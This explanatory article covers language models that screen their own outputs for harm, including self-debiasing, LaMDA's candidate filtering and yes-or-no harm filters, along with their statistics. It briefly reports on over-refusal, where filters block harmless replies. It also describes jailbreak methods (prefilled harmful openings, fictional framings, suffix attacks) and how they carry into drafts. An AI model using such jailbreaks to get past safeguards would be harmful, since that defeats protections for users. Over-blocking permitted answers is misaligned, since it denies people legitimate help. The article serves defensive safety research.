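# Language models that check their own outputs for harm before responding

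## What does it mean for a model to check its own output?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and they sometimes produce text that can do harm, such as insults, hate speech, phishing emails or instructions for making weapons. Developers mostly deal with this by training the model further. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups instead left the model unchanged and had it judge its own text for harm before the user received it, an approach called self-screening.

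Self-screening is a type of guardrail, which *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) defines as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. Some guardrails use fixed rules, and others use a classifier, a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In self-screening, the language model itself labels the text. Filters of various kinds are now widely used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computation and some attacks get past them.

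### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads its context, meaning the user's prompt and everything it has written so far, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the context and starts again. The probability of a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where the bar means "given". Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, and nothing in the procedure goes back to correct them. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that an inappropriate token can't be changed once written and spreads its error through what follows.

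*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed the effect on questions unrelated to harm. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models gave "Yes" or "No" as the first token more than 95% of the time, were often wrong, and then made up a justification. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and offered 13 × 745 as its factors (the product is 9,685). When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said that it is not.

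When shown each of these false claims on its own in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These rates may overstate the models' ability to spot errors, since the right answer was nearly always "no" and a model biased towards "no" would have scored well without knowing anything. Still, the result suggests that many of the errors came from the opening word rather than from missing knowledge.

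### Base models, chat models and jailbreaks

Developers build the model behind a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into a chat model by adjusting its weights (the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network) so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. Often this means rewarding answers that human raters liked.

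The safety part of post-training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of two small open models and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The base version of one of them, Llama 2 7B, answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, and the chat version never did. But when the researchers forced the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate fell to 2.1% without any safety training. When they instead started the chat models' responses with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

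*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a newer training method that suppresses unsafe tokens well into an answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the paper's measure of suppression averaged 9.0 with this method and 3.3 with a standard one.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Qi and colleagues trace several kinds of jailbreak to safety training that mainly affects the first few words of a response. Once a model gets past the point where it would have refused, it tends to give the rest of the answer. Attackers look for jailbreaks that developers haven't yet trained against. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, but add that many current models resist most of the familiar techniques. Self-screening applies after a jailbreak has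 worked on the model but before the answer reaches the user.

### Where a check can act, and what it can do

The timing of a check largely determines how a method can respond. A method can suppress a word before the model writes it, rewind a partly written answer, or rewrite or block a finished draft before the user sees it.

Suppose a user wants a short note to a flatmate who leaves dirty dishes in the sink, and the model is about to write "You are a lazy slob. Wash your plates." The request is harmless, but the insult in the model's reply is a problem.

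Suppression acts on the choice of each token, so it can prevent an insulting sentence from being written. Self-debiasing, for example, lowers the probability of words that the model itself associates with a described fault. If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 40% after "You are a", self-debiasing might cut this to 4%. The note would then be more likely to read "You are a good flatmate, but the plates are piling up."

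With rewinding, the model writes part of a response and then judges it. If the model writes "You are a lazy" and judges this harmful, the method returns to an earlier point, here the beginning, and continues differently, with "Could you wash your plates tonight?" RAIN works this way, and tries several continuations before choosing one.

In critique and revision, the model first completes the draft with the insult in it. It then criticizes the note for calling the flatmate a slob, and rewrites it to keep the point about the plates without the name-calling.

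Blocking needs only one judgement. In a self-examination filter, a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the finished draft is harmful. If the answer is yes, the user gets a notice instead of the note. This removes the insult, but it also leaves a user who made a reasonable request without a note for the fridge.

### What "the same model" means

Only a language model's weights persist from one call to the next, so any other information it uses must be in its context. For a self-check, the software around the model usually calls the same model again with a new context that contains the draft and an instruction to judge it, but not the user's prompt. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) call the model that writes the draft the response generator and the one that judges it the harm filter, and note that the filter can be another instance of the model that wrote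 the draft.

Leaving out the prompt keeps the wording of a jailbreak away from the harm filter, although the attacker still has some influence over the draft. The filter also doesn't have to stay consistent with an answer it has already begun, just as GPT-4 didn't when Zhang and colleagues asked it about the false factor in a new session. But without the prompt, the filter loses information that can determine whether a draft is harmful. For example, "Yes, you can take both" is fine if the user asked about two library books, but may be dangerous if they asked about two medicines.

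Writing and checking are not always fully separate. In RAIN, the model judges its answer before completing it, with its weights unchanged. A model that has to rewrite a draft also needs to see the request, because the request determines what the new version should achieve.

Later research examined the model's internal state instead of asking it for a verdict. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into partly written answers and read the model's state at those tokens. As the answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens but harder to tell apart at the last token of the answer itself. A signal about harm can evidently be present in a model and become readable only when the context marks a new start.

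### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a chat model receives 100 prompts, 50 of them jailbreak attempts and 50 ordinary requests. The model refuses ten of the jailbreak attempts and complies with the other 40, so 40 of its draft responses are harmful and 60 are harmless. A harm filter then judges all 100 drafts.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 36 | 4 | 40 |
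| Harmless drafts | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful drafts that the filter flags, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless drafts that it flags, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, because a filter that flags everything scores 100% on both.

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts after which a harmful answer still reaches the user. Here it is 4 of 50, or 8%; without the filter it would be 40 of 50, or 80%. The chat model's own ten refusals stay in the denominator, so the rate measures the model and the filter together. Phute and colleagues started instead from drafts they had already identified as harmful, and in such a test the attack success rate is one minus the true positive rate.

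The harmlessness rate is the share of answers that a human or model grader judges harmless. Without the filter, it is 60%. With the filter, it is 96% if the grader counts the notice for a blocked draft as a harmless answer, and 93% (54 of 58) if the grader counts only delivered drafts. Neither figure shows that the filter withheld six harmless drafts.

### Who decides what is harmful

Calculating these rates requires knowing which drafts are harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) identified six ways researchers decide this, and counted 18 uses of an existing model and three of human annotators.

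The grader that needs the least computation is a search for refusal phrases. It counts an attack as failed if the answer contains "I cannot" or another phrase on a list, and as successful otherwise. It misclassifies answers that apologise and then comply, as well as refusals in unusual words. It works tolerably well on plain material. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with the consensus of human annotators on answers to 450 test prompts and found 90.0% agreement, while a trained classifier reached 96.3%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used prompts reworded in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and found that a text-matching detector labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

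Searching for harmful words can flag safe outputs and miss dangerous ones. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword score that gives 30 points to a polite refusal because it contains "harmful", "illegal" and "address", and none to a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words.

A stronger model can judge an answer by its meaning. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4, and Li and colleagues used both GPT-4 and people. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio as input, checked a model grader against human labels on 500 answers. The grader missed 3 of the 186 unsafe answers and marked 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe. All 43 were refusals that also explained the danger or suggested something better, so in this case the grader made the defence look worse than it was.

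The error can be much larger under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested model graders on 6,442 human-verified samples from typical attack evaluations and found them on average only slightly better than chance. One reason is that attacks can distort a model's text so much that it no longer resembles the harmful answers on which researchers validated the grader. Accuracy also depends on the subject. The six models in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) often contradicted one another, and were better at recognising violence than unsafe financial advice. Yet in *Single Canonical Prompts* a recent Claude model and a human annotator agreed closely on which answers were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because results vary this much, a model-graded attack success rate is about as reliable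 as the human check of its grader.

Human raters also disagree. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of rated chatbot conversations, an expert judged 30% of the conversations unsafe that the crowd of raters had called safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) examined the Helpful and Harmless dataset from the AI company Anthropic, on which Li and colleagues measured their harmlessness rates. Two rounds of labels on 400 items agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. Yet the number of harmful items was similar in both rounds, 162 and 170, so graders can disagree on many individual answers and still arrive at nearly the same rate.

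### The main methods by date

- 2021: self-debiasing, which suppresses words before the model writes them.
- December 2022: critique and revision, in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. Anthropic used the model's judgements of its own text to produce training data, but the loop can also run by itself on a single draft.
- August 2023: the self-examination filter of Phute and colleagues, which blocks finished drafts.
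- September 2023: RAIN, which rewinds partly written answers.
- Also in 2023: three open-source toolkits that Dong and colleagues review, NeMo Guardrails from Nvidia, Guardrails AI, and Llama Guard from Meta. Llama Guard is a separate classifier, and so the natural rival to a model that checks itself.

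## How can a model make its own harmful words less likely?

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) uses what a model has already learned about harmful text to help it avoid writing such text. A model trained on a great deal of online abuse has also learned what abuse looks like, so a short description of a fault, such as "a threat", may be enough for it to recognise and avoid that fault. The method needs no word list or labelled examples, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Banning a list of words is the simplest way to stop a model from writing insults, but it misses insults that contain no listed word and blocks harmless uses of many listed words. Cleaning the training data by hand would avoid this problem, but models learn from far too much text for that.

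### Self-diagnosis

Before using this knowledge to change what a model writes, Schick and colleagues checked that the model had it. In self-diagnosis, the model reads a text followed by a question asking whether the text contains a described fault. The models they tested were base models, which may continue a question with almost anything, so the researchers didn't wait for a written answer. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

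p(y | x) = p(Yes | sdg(x, y)) / [p(Yes | sdg(x, y)) + p(No | sdg(x, y))]

Here x is the text, y is the description of the fault, and sdg(x, y) is the self-diagnosis prompt that combines them. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the result is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. The remaining 0.92, which the model assigned to other words, doesn't affect the result.

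The descriptions came from Perspective API, an online tool that scores text for several kinds of abuse. Its description of toxicity, for example, is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". The researchers took their texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text. For each of six faults, they used the 10,000 texts that Perspective API scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

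Accuracy rose steeply with model size. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7%, and the largest model in Google's T5 family averaged 87.3%. The ability therefore seems to depend on model size, so a method that relies on it can't be expected to work on a very small model.

These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the test left out all the borderline texts. They also measure agreement with Perspective API, which itself makes mistakes. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023), in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, adding insults and political bias to the six original faults. Accuracy averaged 65.8%, ranging from 61% for attacks on someone's identity to 72% for insults. They attribute the drop to an update of the dataset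 that added text from GPT-3, a later and larger model. If they are right, GPT-2 XL was worse at judging text from a more capable model.

### The self-debiasing algorithm

Self-debiasing uses the same knowledge while the model is writing. It compares the model's normal predictions with its predictions under a prompt that invites the fault. For each new word, the procedure is as follows. (Strictly, it works on tokens.)

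1. The model reads x, which is the user's prompt and everything written so far, and gives every possible next word w its normal probability, p(w | x).
2. The software places a sentence before the same text stating that what follows contains the fault y. The model reads this inviting prompt, sdb(x, y), and gives every word a second probability, p(w | sdb(x, y)).
3. The software subtracts the second probability from the first: Δ(w, x, y) = p(w | x) − p(w | sdb(x, y)). A negative Δ means that the word is more likely when the model expects the fault.
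4. The software multiplies each word's normal probability by a scaling factor α. If Δ is zero or positive, α = 1 and the word keeps its weight. If Δ is negative, α = e^(λΔ), where e is about 2.718 and λ, the decay constant, is a positive number that sets how severe the penalty is.
5. The software divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. It then chooses a word, adds it to x and returns to the first step.

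Suppose the model has written "You are a lazy" in the note to the flatmate. It gives "slob" a probability of 0.20 normally and 0.50 under the inviting prompt, so Δ is −0.30. With a decay constant of 10, the scaling factor is e^(−3), or about 0.05, which reduces the weight of "slob" from 0.20 to about 0.01. If the other words keep their combined weight of 0.80, dividing by the new total gives "slob" a final probability of 0.01 / 0.81, or roughly 1.2%.

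The decay constant has a large effect, as the scaling factors for three invented words show.

| Normal probability | Probability under inviting prompt | Δ | α, λ = 10 | α, λ = 50 | α, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0000003 | almost 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | −0.009 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The second row shows the risk of setting λ too high. The inviting prompt barely changes the word's probability, which suggests that the word is harmless, but at λ = 100 it loses nearly two thirds of its weight. The third row shows a weakness of the formula. The word is ten times as likely under the inviting prompt, which is strong evidence that it is harmful, but at λ = 50 it keeps 64% of its weight. The formula uses the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, so it acts strongly on words the model was likely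 to write and only weakly on rare ones.

Schick and colleagues asked the model for the fault and then steered away from it, instead of telling it to avoid the fault, because language models of that time handled negation poorly. A model told not to write threats might become more likely to write them, since the instruction puts the idea of threats into its context.

The method can suppress several faults at once. The software makes a separate prompt inviting each fault, then uses the lowest Δ that each word gets across these prompts. Each added fault requires one more calculation per word.

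### What self-debiasing achieved

Schick and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 1,225 prompts that had reliably led several language models to produce toxic text. The model wrote a short continuation of each prompt, and Perspective API scored it for the six faults. The table below gives the share of continuations that showed each fault, with and without self-debiasing at λ = 50. The last column comes from Kumar and colleagues, who used the same decay constant but different prompts. They measured the change in the average score instead of the share of faulty continuations.

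| Fault | Without | With | Change | Change in Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 61.1% | 34.7% | −43% | −43% |
| Severe toxicity | 51.1% | 23.6% | −54% | −63% |
| Sexually explicit text | 36.1% | 20.4% | −43% | −41% |
| Threat | 16.2% | 7.8% | −52% | −54% |
| Profanity | 53.5% | 29.2% | −45% | −47% |
| Identity attack | 18.2% | 9.3% | −49% | −53% |
| Insult | not tested | not tested | not tested | −27% |
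| Political bias | not tested | not tested | not tested | −21% |

Self-debiasing reduced the six original faults by an average of 47% in the first study and 50% in the second, so the main result replicated well. On the first study's prompts, a list of banned words cut the average by 31%, and further training on non-toxic text cut it by 17%. At least on this model, self-debiasing was therefore more effective than further training, which changes the model's weights.

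To see whether the model still wrote normal English, the researchers measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. For a text of n words it is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where wᵢ is the i-th word, and the sum runs over all n words. A single word with a probability of zero would make the result infinite, which is one reason the algorithm shrinks probabilities without ever setting them to zero.

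GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 17.5 without self-debiasing. At λ = 10, perplexity was 17.6 and the six faults fell by an average of 27%. At λ = 50, it was 19.2 and the average reduction was 47%. At λ = 100, it was 21.4 and the average reduction was 55%. About half of the largest reduction therefore came with almost no loss of fluency, while going from 47% to 55% reduced fluency more than going from zero to 47% had. Perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't measure whether an individual continuation makes sense. When Kumar and colleagues read through examples, they found some that were unintelligible and one that broke off early.

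*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compared the method with other ways of reducing bias and found it the strongest. The method consistently reduced gender bias in all four models tested and also appeared to work on racial and religious bias, with minimal effect on the models' ability to predict text. Most of the other techniques made the models worse at predicting text, which can itself make a model look less biased.

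Schick and colleagues say their method does not eliminate biased text. Even at λ = 50, more than a third of the continuations were still toxic. They also note that Perspective API can miss subtle bias and rely too much on individual words, so the measured gains may be largest where the tool is best at detecting bias.

Another limit is that a model can recognise a fault in a finished text and still fail to avoid it while writing. Of the eight faults that Kumar and colleagues tested, GPT-2 XL recognised insults most accurately, yet self-debiasing reduced them by only 27%. They attribute this to the method adjusting one word at a time. Removing a few swear words eliminates much profanity, but the model can express the same insult in other words. In the political texts, the frequency of "Trump" fell most, but removing a name doesn't make a one-sided sentence balanced. The same difficulty probably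 applies to dangerous instructions, since most of their words are ordinary, but neither study tested these.

### Later methods of suppression

*Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) also compares normal predictions with harmful ones, but it gets the harmful ones from a second model. It uses toxic prompts to draw toxic text from a model, then fine-tunes a copy of the model on that text, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. When the original model writes, the method lowers the ranking of candidate words that the toxic copy is likely to produce. It doesn't need a large additional collection of text or a separate classifier, but it does need a training run and a second set of weights. Self-debiasing avoids both by adding a single sentence to the prompt.

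*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) applies the idea to chat models, which often receive a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. ROSE runs the model with both its normal system prompt and a "reverse" prompt designed to bring out harmful answers. At each step, it takes every word's raw score under the normal prompt, before conversion to a probability, and subtracts a weighted version of the word's score under the reverse prompt. A difference between raw scores corresponds to a ratio between probabilities, so a rare word that becomes ten times as likely under the reverse prompt gets a substantial penalty, which it would not get under the formula of Schick and colleagues.

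By 2024, self-debiasing was a baseline for newer methods. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) introduced SASA, which also needs no external model to score the text. At a similar perplexity of about 15, SASA had a toxicity score of 0.267, against 0.380 for self-debiasing. Self-debiasing did much better than another method built on a negative prompt, which had a toxicity score of 0.77 and three times SASA's perplexity. Methods that rely on a negative prompt can evidently fail badly if they don't control the prompt's effect on the generated text.

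### LaMDA: one trained model that writes and scores

A model can also write several complete replies and discard the unsafe ones. Because it judges each reply as a whole, it can catch an insult that a word-by-word check would miss. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google dialogue models that worked this way. The largest had 137 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as GPT-2 XL.

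The researchers used human ratings to teach LaMDA what to reject. They wrote a list of safety objectives covering violence, slurs, conspiracy theories, medical claims and financial advice. Crowdworkers then held 8,000 conversations with the model, totaling 48,000 turns. In some they talked naturally, in others they raised sensitive topics, and in others they tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply against the objectives, and it counted as safe if at least two of them cleared it on every objective.

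Fine-tuning on these ratings taught one model both to write replies and to rate them. Some training examples contained a conversation and a reply, and the model learned to produce the reply. Others contained a conversation, a reply and the word "UNSAFE", and the model learned to predict the rating that came next, 0 or 1. It learned in the same way to rate how sensible, specific and interesting a reply was.

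When a user writes to LaMDA, the model first generates several candidate replies. For each one, the software adds the name of the attribute and reads the probability that the model gives to the desired rating. This is cheap, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply and has to read only a few more tokens. The software drops every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the others by

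3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's predicted probability that the reply has that quality.

Suppose three candidates remain for a user who asks how to get a flatmate to do the dishes. The first calls the flatmate a slob and gets a safety score of 0.4. The second suggests a friendly chat and gets 0.95 for safety, 0.9 for sensibleness, 0.4 for specificity and 0.2 for interestingness. The third proposes a weekly rota and gets 0.97, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 on the same measures. With a safety threshold of 0.8, the first candidate is removed, whatever its quality. The other two are ranked by adding their quality scores, with sensibleness counted three times. The second scores 3.3 and the third 3.6, so the user receives the rota. Unlike a filter that can only block, this procedure still gives the user an answer as long as one candidate passes.

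The researchers also used the trained scorers to rate 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data. They kept 800,000 that were safe and of good quality, and fine-tuned the model on those. Google Research's blog post *LaMDA* describes the purpose as raising the share of good candidate responses. If the model rarely writes anything unsafe, fewer responses have to be filtered out.

Crowdworkers rated the models' replies to 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. They rated 88% of the largest model's replies safe before fine-tuning, 94.6% after fine-tuning for quality and safety with the filter in place, and 95.2% in the final version, which had also learned to look up facts. Size mattered much less than training. The smallest finished model, with 2 billion parameters, reached 93.8%, well above the untuned model almost 70 times its size.

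The version that scored 94.6% had both the filter and the fine-tuning on cleaned dialogue, and Thoppilan and colleagues report no result for either alone, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed. The people who tried to provoke the model tended to find common problems and miss rare ones. They and the crowdworkers who labelled the replies were all in the United States, so the scores reflect one country's idea of a safe reply.

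### What training adds

Self-debiasing defines harm with a phrase in the prompt, which the model interprets using what it learned in pre-training. A developer can apply the method to a new fault at once by describing the fault in a few words, provided that the model can already recognise it from that description. LaMDA's definition of harm comes from thousands of human ratings. These can capture distinctions that a short phrase would hardly convey, such as the line between general information about investing and financial advice, but to move that line a developer needs new ratings and another round of training.

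LaMDA rates each reply with the full conversation in its context, unlike a filter that is given only the draft. The conversation includes the user's question, but also any jailbreak.

More recent methods aim for the benefits of training without the human ratings. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) have a model find and correct toxic passages in its own text, then fine-tune it on the toxic and corrected versions. *Self-Debias* (2026), which has little in common with the 2021 method of the same name, also uses training. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored an average of 9.5 points lower on the paper's tests when prompted to correct itself, but after the training, self-correction improved its results at every stage.

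## How does a yes-or-no check of a finished draft work?

LaMDA needed thousands of human ratings before it could score its own replies. In *LLM Self Defense* (first published in August 2023, last revised in May 2024), Phute and colleagues use no such ratings and ask a model directly whether a finished draft is harmful. Their method relies on chat models already being able to follow an instruction without examples and to interpret the word "harmful" using what they have learned about social norms.

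The procedure has four steps.

1. The response generator reads the user's prompt and writes a complete draft.
2. The software inserts the draft into a fixed question and leaves out the prompt.
3. The harm filter, which can be a second call to the same model, reads the question and the draft. It answers either "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful".
4. If the answer is no, the software delivers the draft. If it is yes, the software withholds the draft and the user gets a notice.

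The question begins "Does the following text contain harmful content", followed by the draft and the two permitted answers. It doesn't define harm or list forbidden subjects, so a developer can set up the filter in minutes but has little control over what it treats as harmful. A pharmacy that wants to block advice on doses but allow swearing can't do this with the word "harmful" alone. Phute and colleagues suggest adding examples of harm to the question. Nvidia's toolkit NeMo Guardrails offers a similar check with a question that developers can edit.

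### What the filter doesn't see

The filter never receives the user's prompt, so a jailbreak can affect the verdict only through the draft. This should help against suffix attacks, in which an attacker uses an optimisation procedure to find a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The filter doesn't receive that string unless the draft repeats it.

A jailbreak that relies on a story is harder to keep away from the filter, because the story can carry over into the draft. One harmful GPT-3.5 draft that Phute and colleagues reproduce is a guide to writing phishing emails. It mentions a "spy character" and a group of rebels, which evidently come from a fictional setting in the prompt. The filter therefore reads part of the same fictional framing that worked on the response generator.

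Leaving out the prompt also helps because a filter that reads both the prompt and the response might block a harmless refusal of a harmful request. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) examined 1,250 exchanges with two commercial models and found that the response was usually less harmful than the prompt.

The loss is greatest when a draft contains harmful material for a good reason. Suppose an office manager asks for a sample phishing email to train new staff to spot them. The filter receives only the phishing email, so "yes" is a sensible answer to the question it is given. Text that argues against something harmful can also cause false alarms. In a case from *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), a user claimed that members of a religious group were less intelligent than other people. The model replied that this was inaccurate and rooted in a harmful stereotype. Human raters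 judged the reply safe in every category, but a response filter flagged it and a refusal replaced it.

Some later checkers read the user's request as well as the model's response. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a separate classifier whose instructions contain both. The classifier has the request as context but is asked only whether the response is harmful.

A checker that has the context may not use it. *BeaverTails* (2023) gave questions and answers together to Perspective API, the scoring tool that Schick and colleagues had used. The tool gave low harm scores to answers about terrorism, weapons and drugs that human raters, GPT-4 and the paper's own moderation model all judged harmful. Adding text without harmful keywords also tended to lower its scores.

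### The experiment

Phute and colleagues tested the filter with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each model. To get the harmful ones, they modified requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. They mostly got GPT-3.5 to comply by using hypothetical or fictional settings, and Llama 2 by having it continue a text that already agreed to the request.

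Each model then judged its own responses and those of the other model. The researchers ran every test twice, once with the question before the response and once with the question after it. In the table below, accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct.

| Harm filter | Response generator | Position of question | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
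| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Before | 98.0% | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | After | 99.0% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Before | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | After | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | Before | 77.0% | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | After | 94.6% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | Before | 60.0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | After | 81.8% | 1.00 | 0.38 |

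GPT-3.5 filtered this material very accurately. When the question came after the response, it made one mistake in 200 verdicts, failing to flag a harmful response that it had written itself.

Llama 2 had the same true positive rates as GPT-3.5 but wrongly flagged many harmless responses. When the question came first, it flagged 40 of the 50 harmless responses from GPT-3.5. Its accuracy in that test was 60%, compared with 50% for a filter that flags everything, so its perfect true positive rate is weak evidence that it could tell harmful text from harmless text. It also made mistakes on easy cases, such as flagging a response to "Steps to open a spreadsheet".

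Llama 2 also flagged its own harmless responses as harmful much less often than it flagged those of GPT-3.5. The two sets contained different texts, so this doesn't show that it favoured its own writing. Each model missed one or two of its own harmful responses and none of the other model's, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### Why the question should come last

Putting the question after the text instead of before it cut Llama 2's false positive rate from 0.42 to 0.09 on text it had generated, and from 0.80 to 0.38 on text from GPT-3.5. The change adds no computation, because the prompt contains the same words in either order. Phute and colleagues think that a model told to look for harm before it reads a text becomes overly cautious.

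Research on reading comprehension suggests a more general cause. *It Is Not About What You Say* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) tested nine language models on passages and questions about them, presented in both orders. Across three datasets, accuracy averaged 36.4% with the question first and 49.9% with the passage first. On one set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 72.9% when the passage came first. Putting the passage first helped in all but two cases, both with older models, where it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

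Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, traced a similar effect to causal attention, which most chat models use. A model with causal attention can draw only on earlier tokens when it processes each token. If the question comes first, the model processes it without any information from the passage and can't process it again after reading the passage.

The researchers tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Putting the passage before the question and answer options raised accuracy by 14.7 points on average. They considered two other explanations for this difference. If the models were unused to seeing the passage last, examples in that format should have helped a lot, but five examples added only 3.1 points. If the models had forgotten the options by the end of the passage, they should have been unable to repeat them, but they could.

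Other results supported causal attention as the cause:

- Models that read in both directions showed almost no gap between the two orders.
- With the passage last, accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage at all.
- With the passage first, blocking the options from drawing on it cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- With the passage last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

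This could explain Llama 2's pattern of errors. A model that makes poor use of a text has to fall back on its default answer. If safety training had made "harmful" Llama 2's default, putting the question first would produce many false alarms while hardly affecting the detection of harmful drafts, which is what happened. The explanation is untested for harm filters, and it fits this one imperfectly because, in Phute and colleagues' wording, the two permitted answers come after the draft even when the question comes before it, so the model can process those answers in light of the draft.

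Ok and Lee also found that the gap roughly halved when a model reasoned step by step before answering, because the reasoning comes after both the passage and the options. A harm filter could also reason first, but every check would be slower because the filter would have to write a paragraph instead of a few words.

The effect of question order on Llama 2's false alarms is too large to be explained by chance. With 50 responses, a measured rate of 42% is compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 56%, and a measured rate of 9% with a true rate of about 4% to 22%. These ranges don't overlap, and neither do those for GPT-3.5's text. When GPT-3.5 was the filter, moving the question changed only one verdict.

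### Does attack success fall to "virtually 0"?

Phute and colleagues say the filter reduces the attack success rate to "virtually 0". In another version of the paper, they put it at 0.02 in one place, which matches the table's figure for a model that judges its own text. GPT-3.5 missed one of its own 50 harmful responses.

Fifty responses are too few to measure such a low rate precisely. The usual way to calculate a margin of error assumes that results vary along a bell curve. For 49 successes out of 50, it gives a range of about 94% to 102%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for small tests of language models, shows that this method fails on small samples and recommends others, including the Wilson interval. For 49 out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 89% to almost 100%, so the true attack success rate could be from under 1% to about 10%.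 Even with 50 out of 50, the true detection rate could be as low as 93%.

A larger sample would narrow this range but wouldn't make the responses harder to judge. Llama 2 often continued a harmful text in the same tone without providing anything harmful, so Phute and colleagues selected explicitly harmful responses by hand. This is a reasonable way to make sure the harmful set is harmful, but it also removes the borderline cases, where a filter is most likely to fail. Schick and colleagues also left out borderline cases when they tested self-diagnosis only on the most and least toxic texts.

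The responses from Llama 2 were easy to recognise for another reason. In all the examples in the paper, they begin by introducing the harmful content that follows. One introduces a fake news story meant to cause panic, but continues with a garbled remark about the San Francisco Bay Area. A filter could flag it from the first sentence. These openings also repeat much of the information in the prompt, which was deliberately withheld from the filter. The test therefore shows little about how well the filter catches drafts that provide dangerous information without such an introduction.

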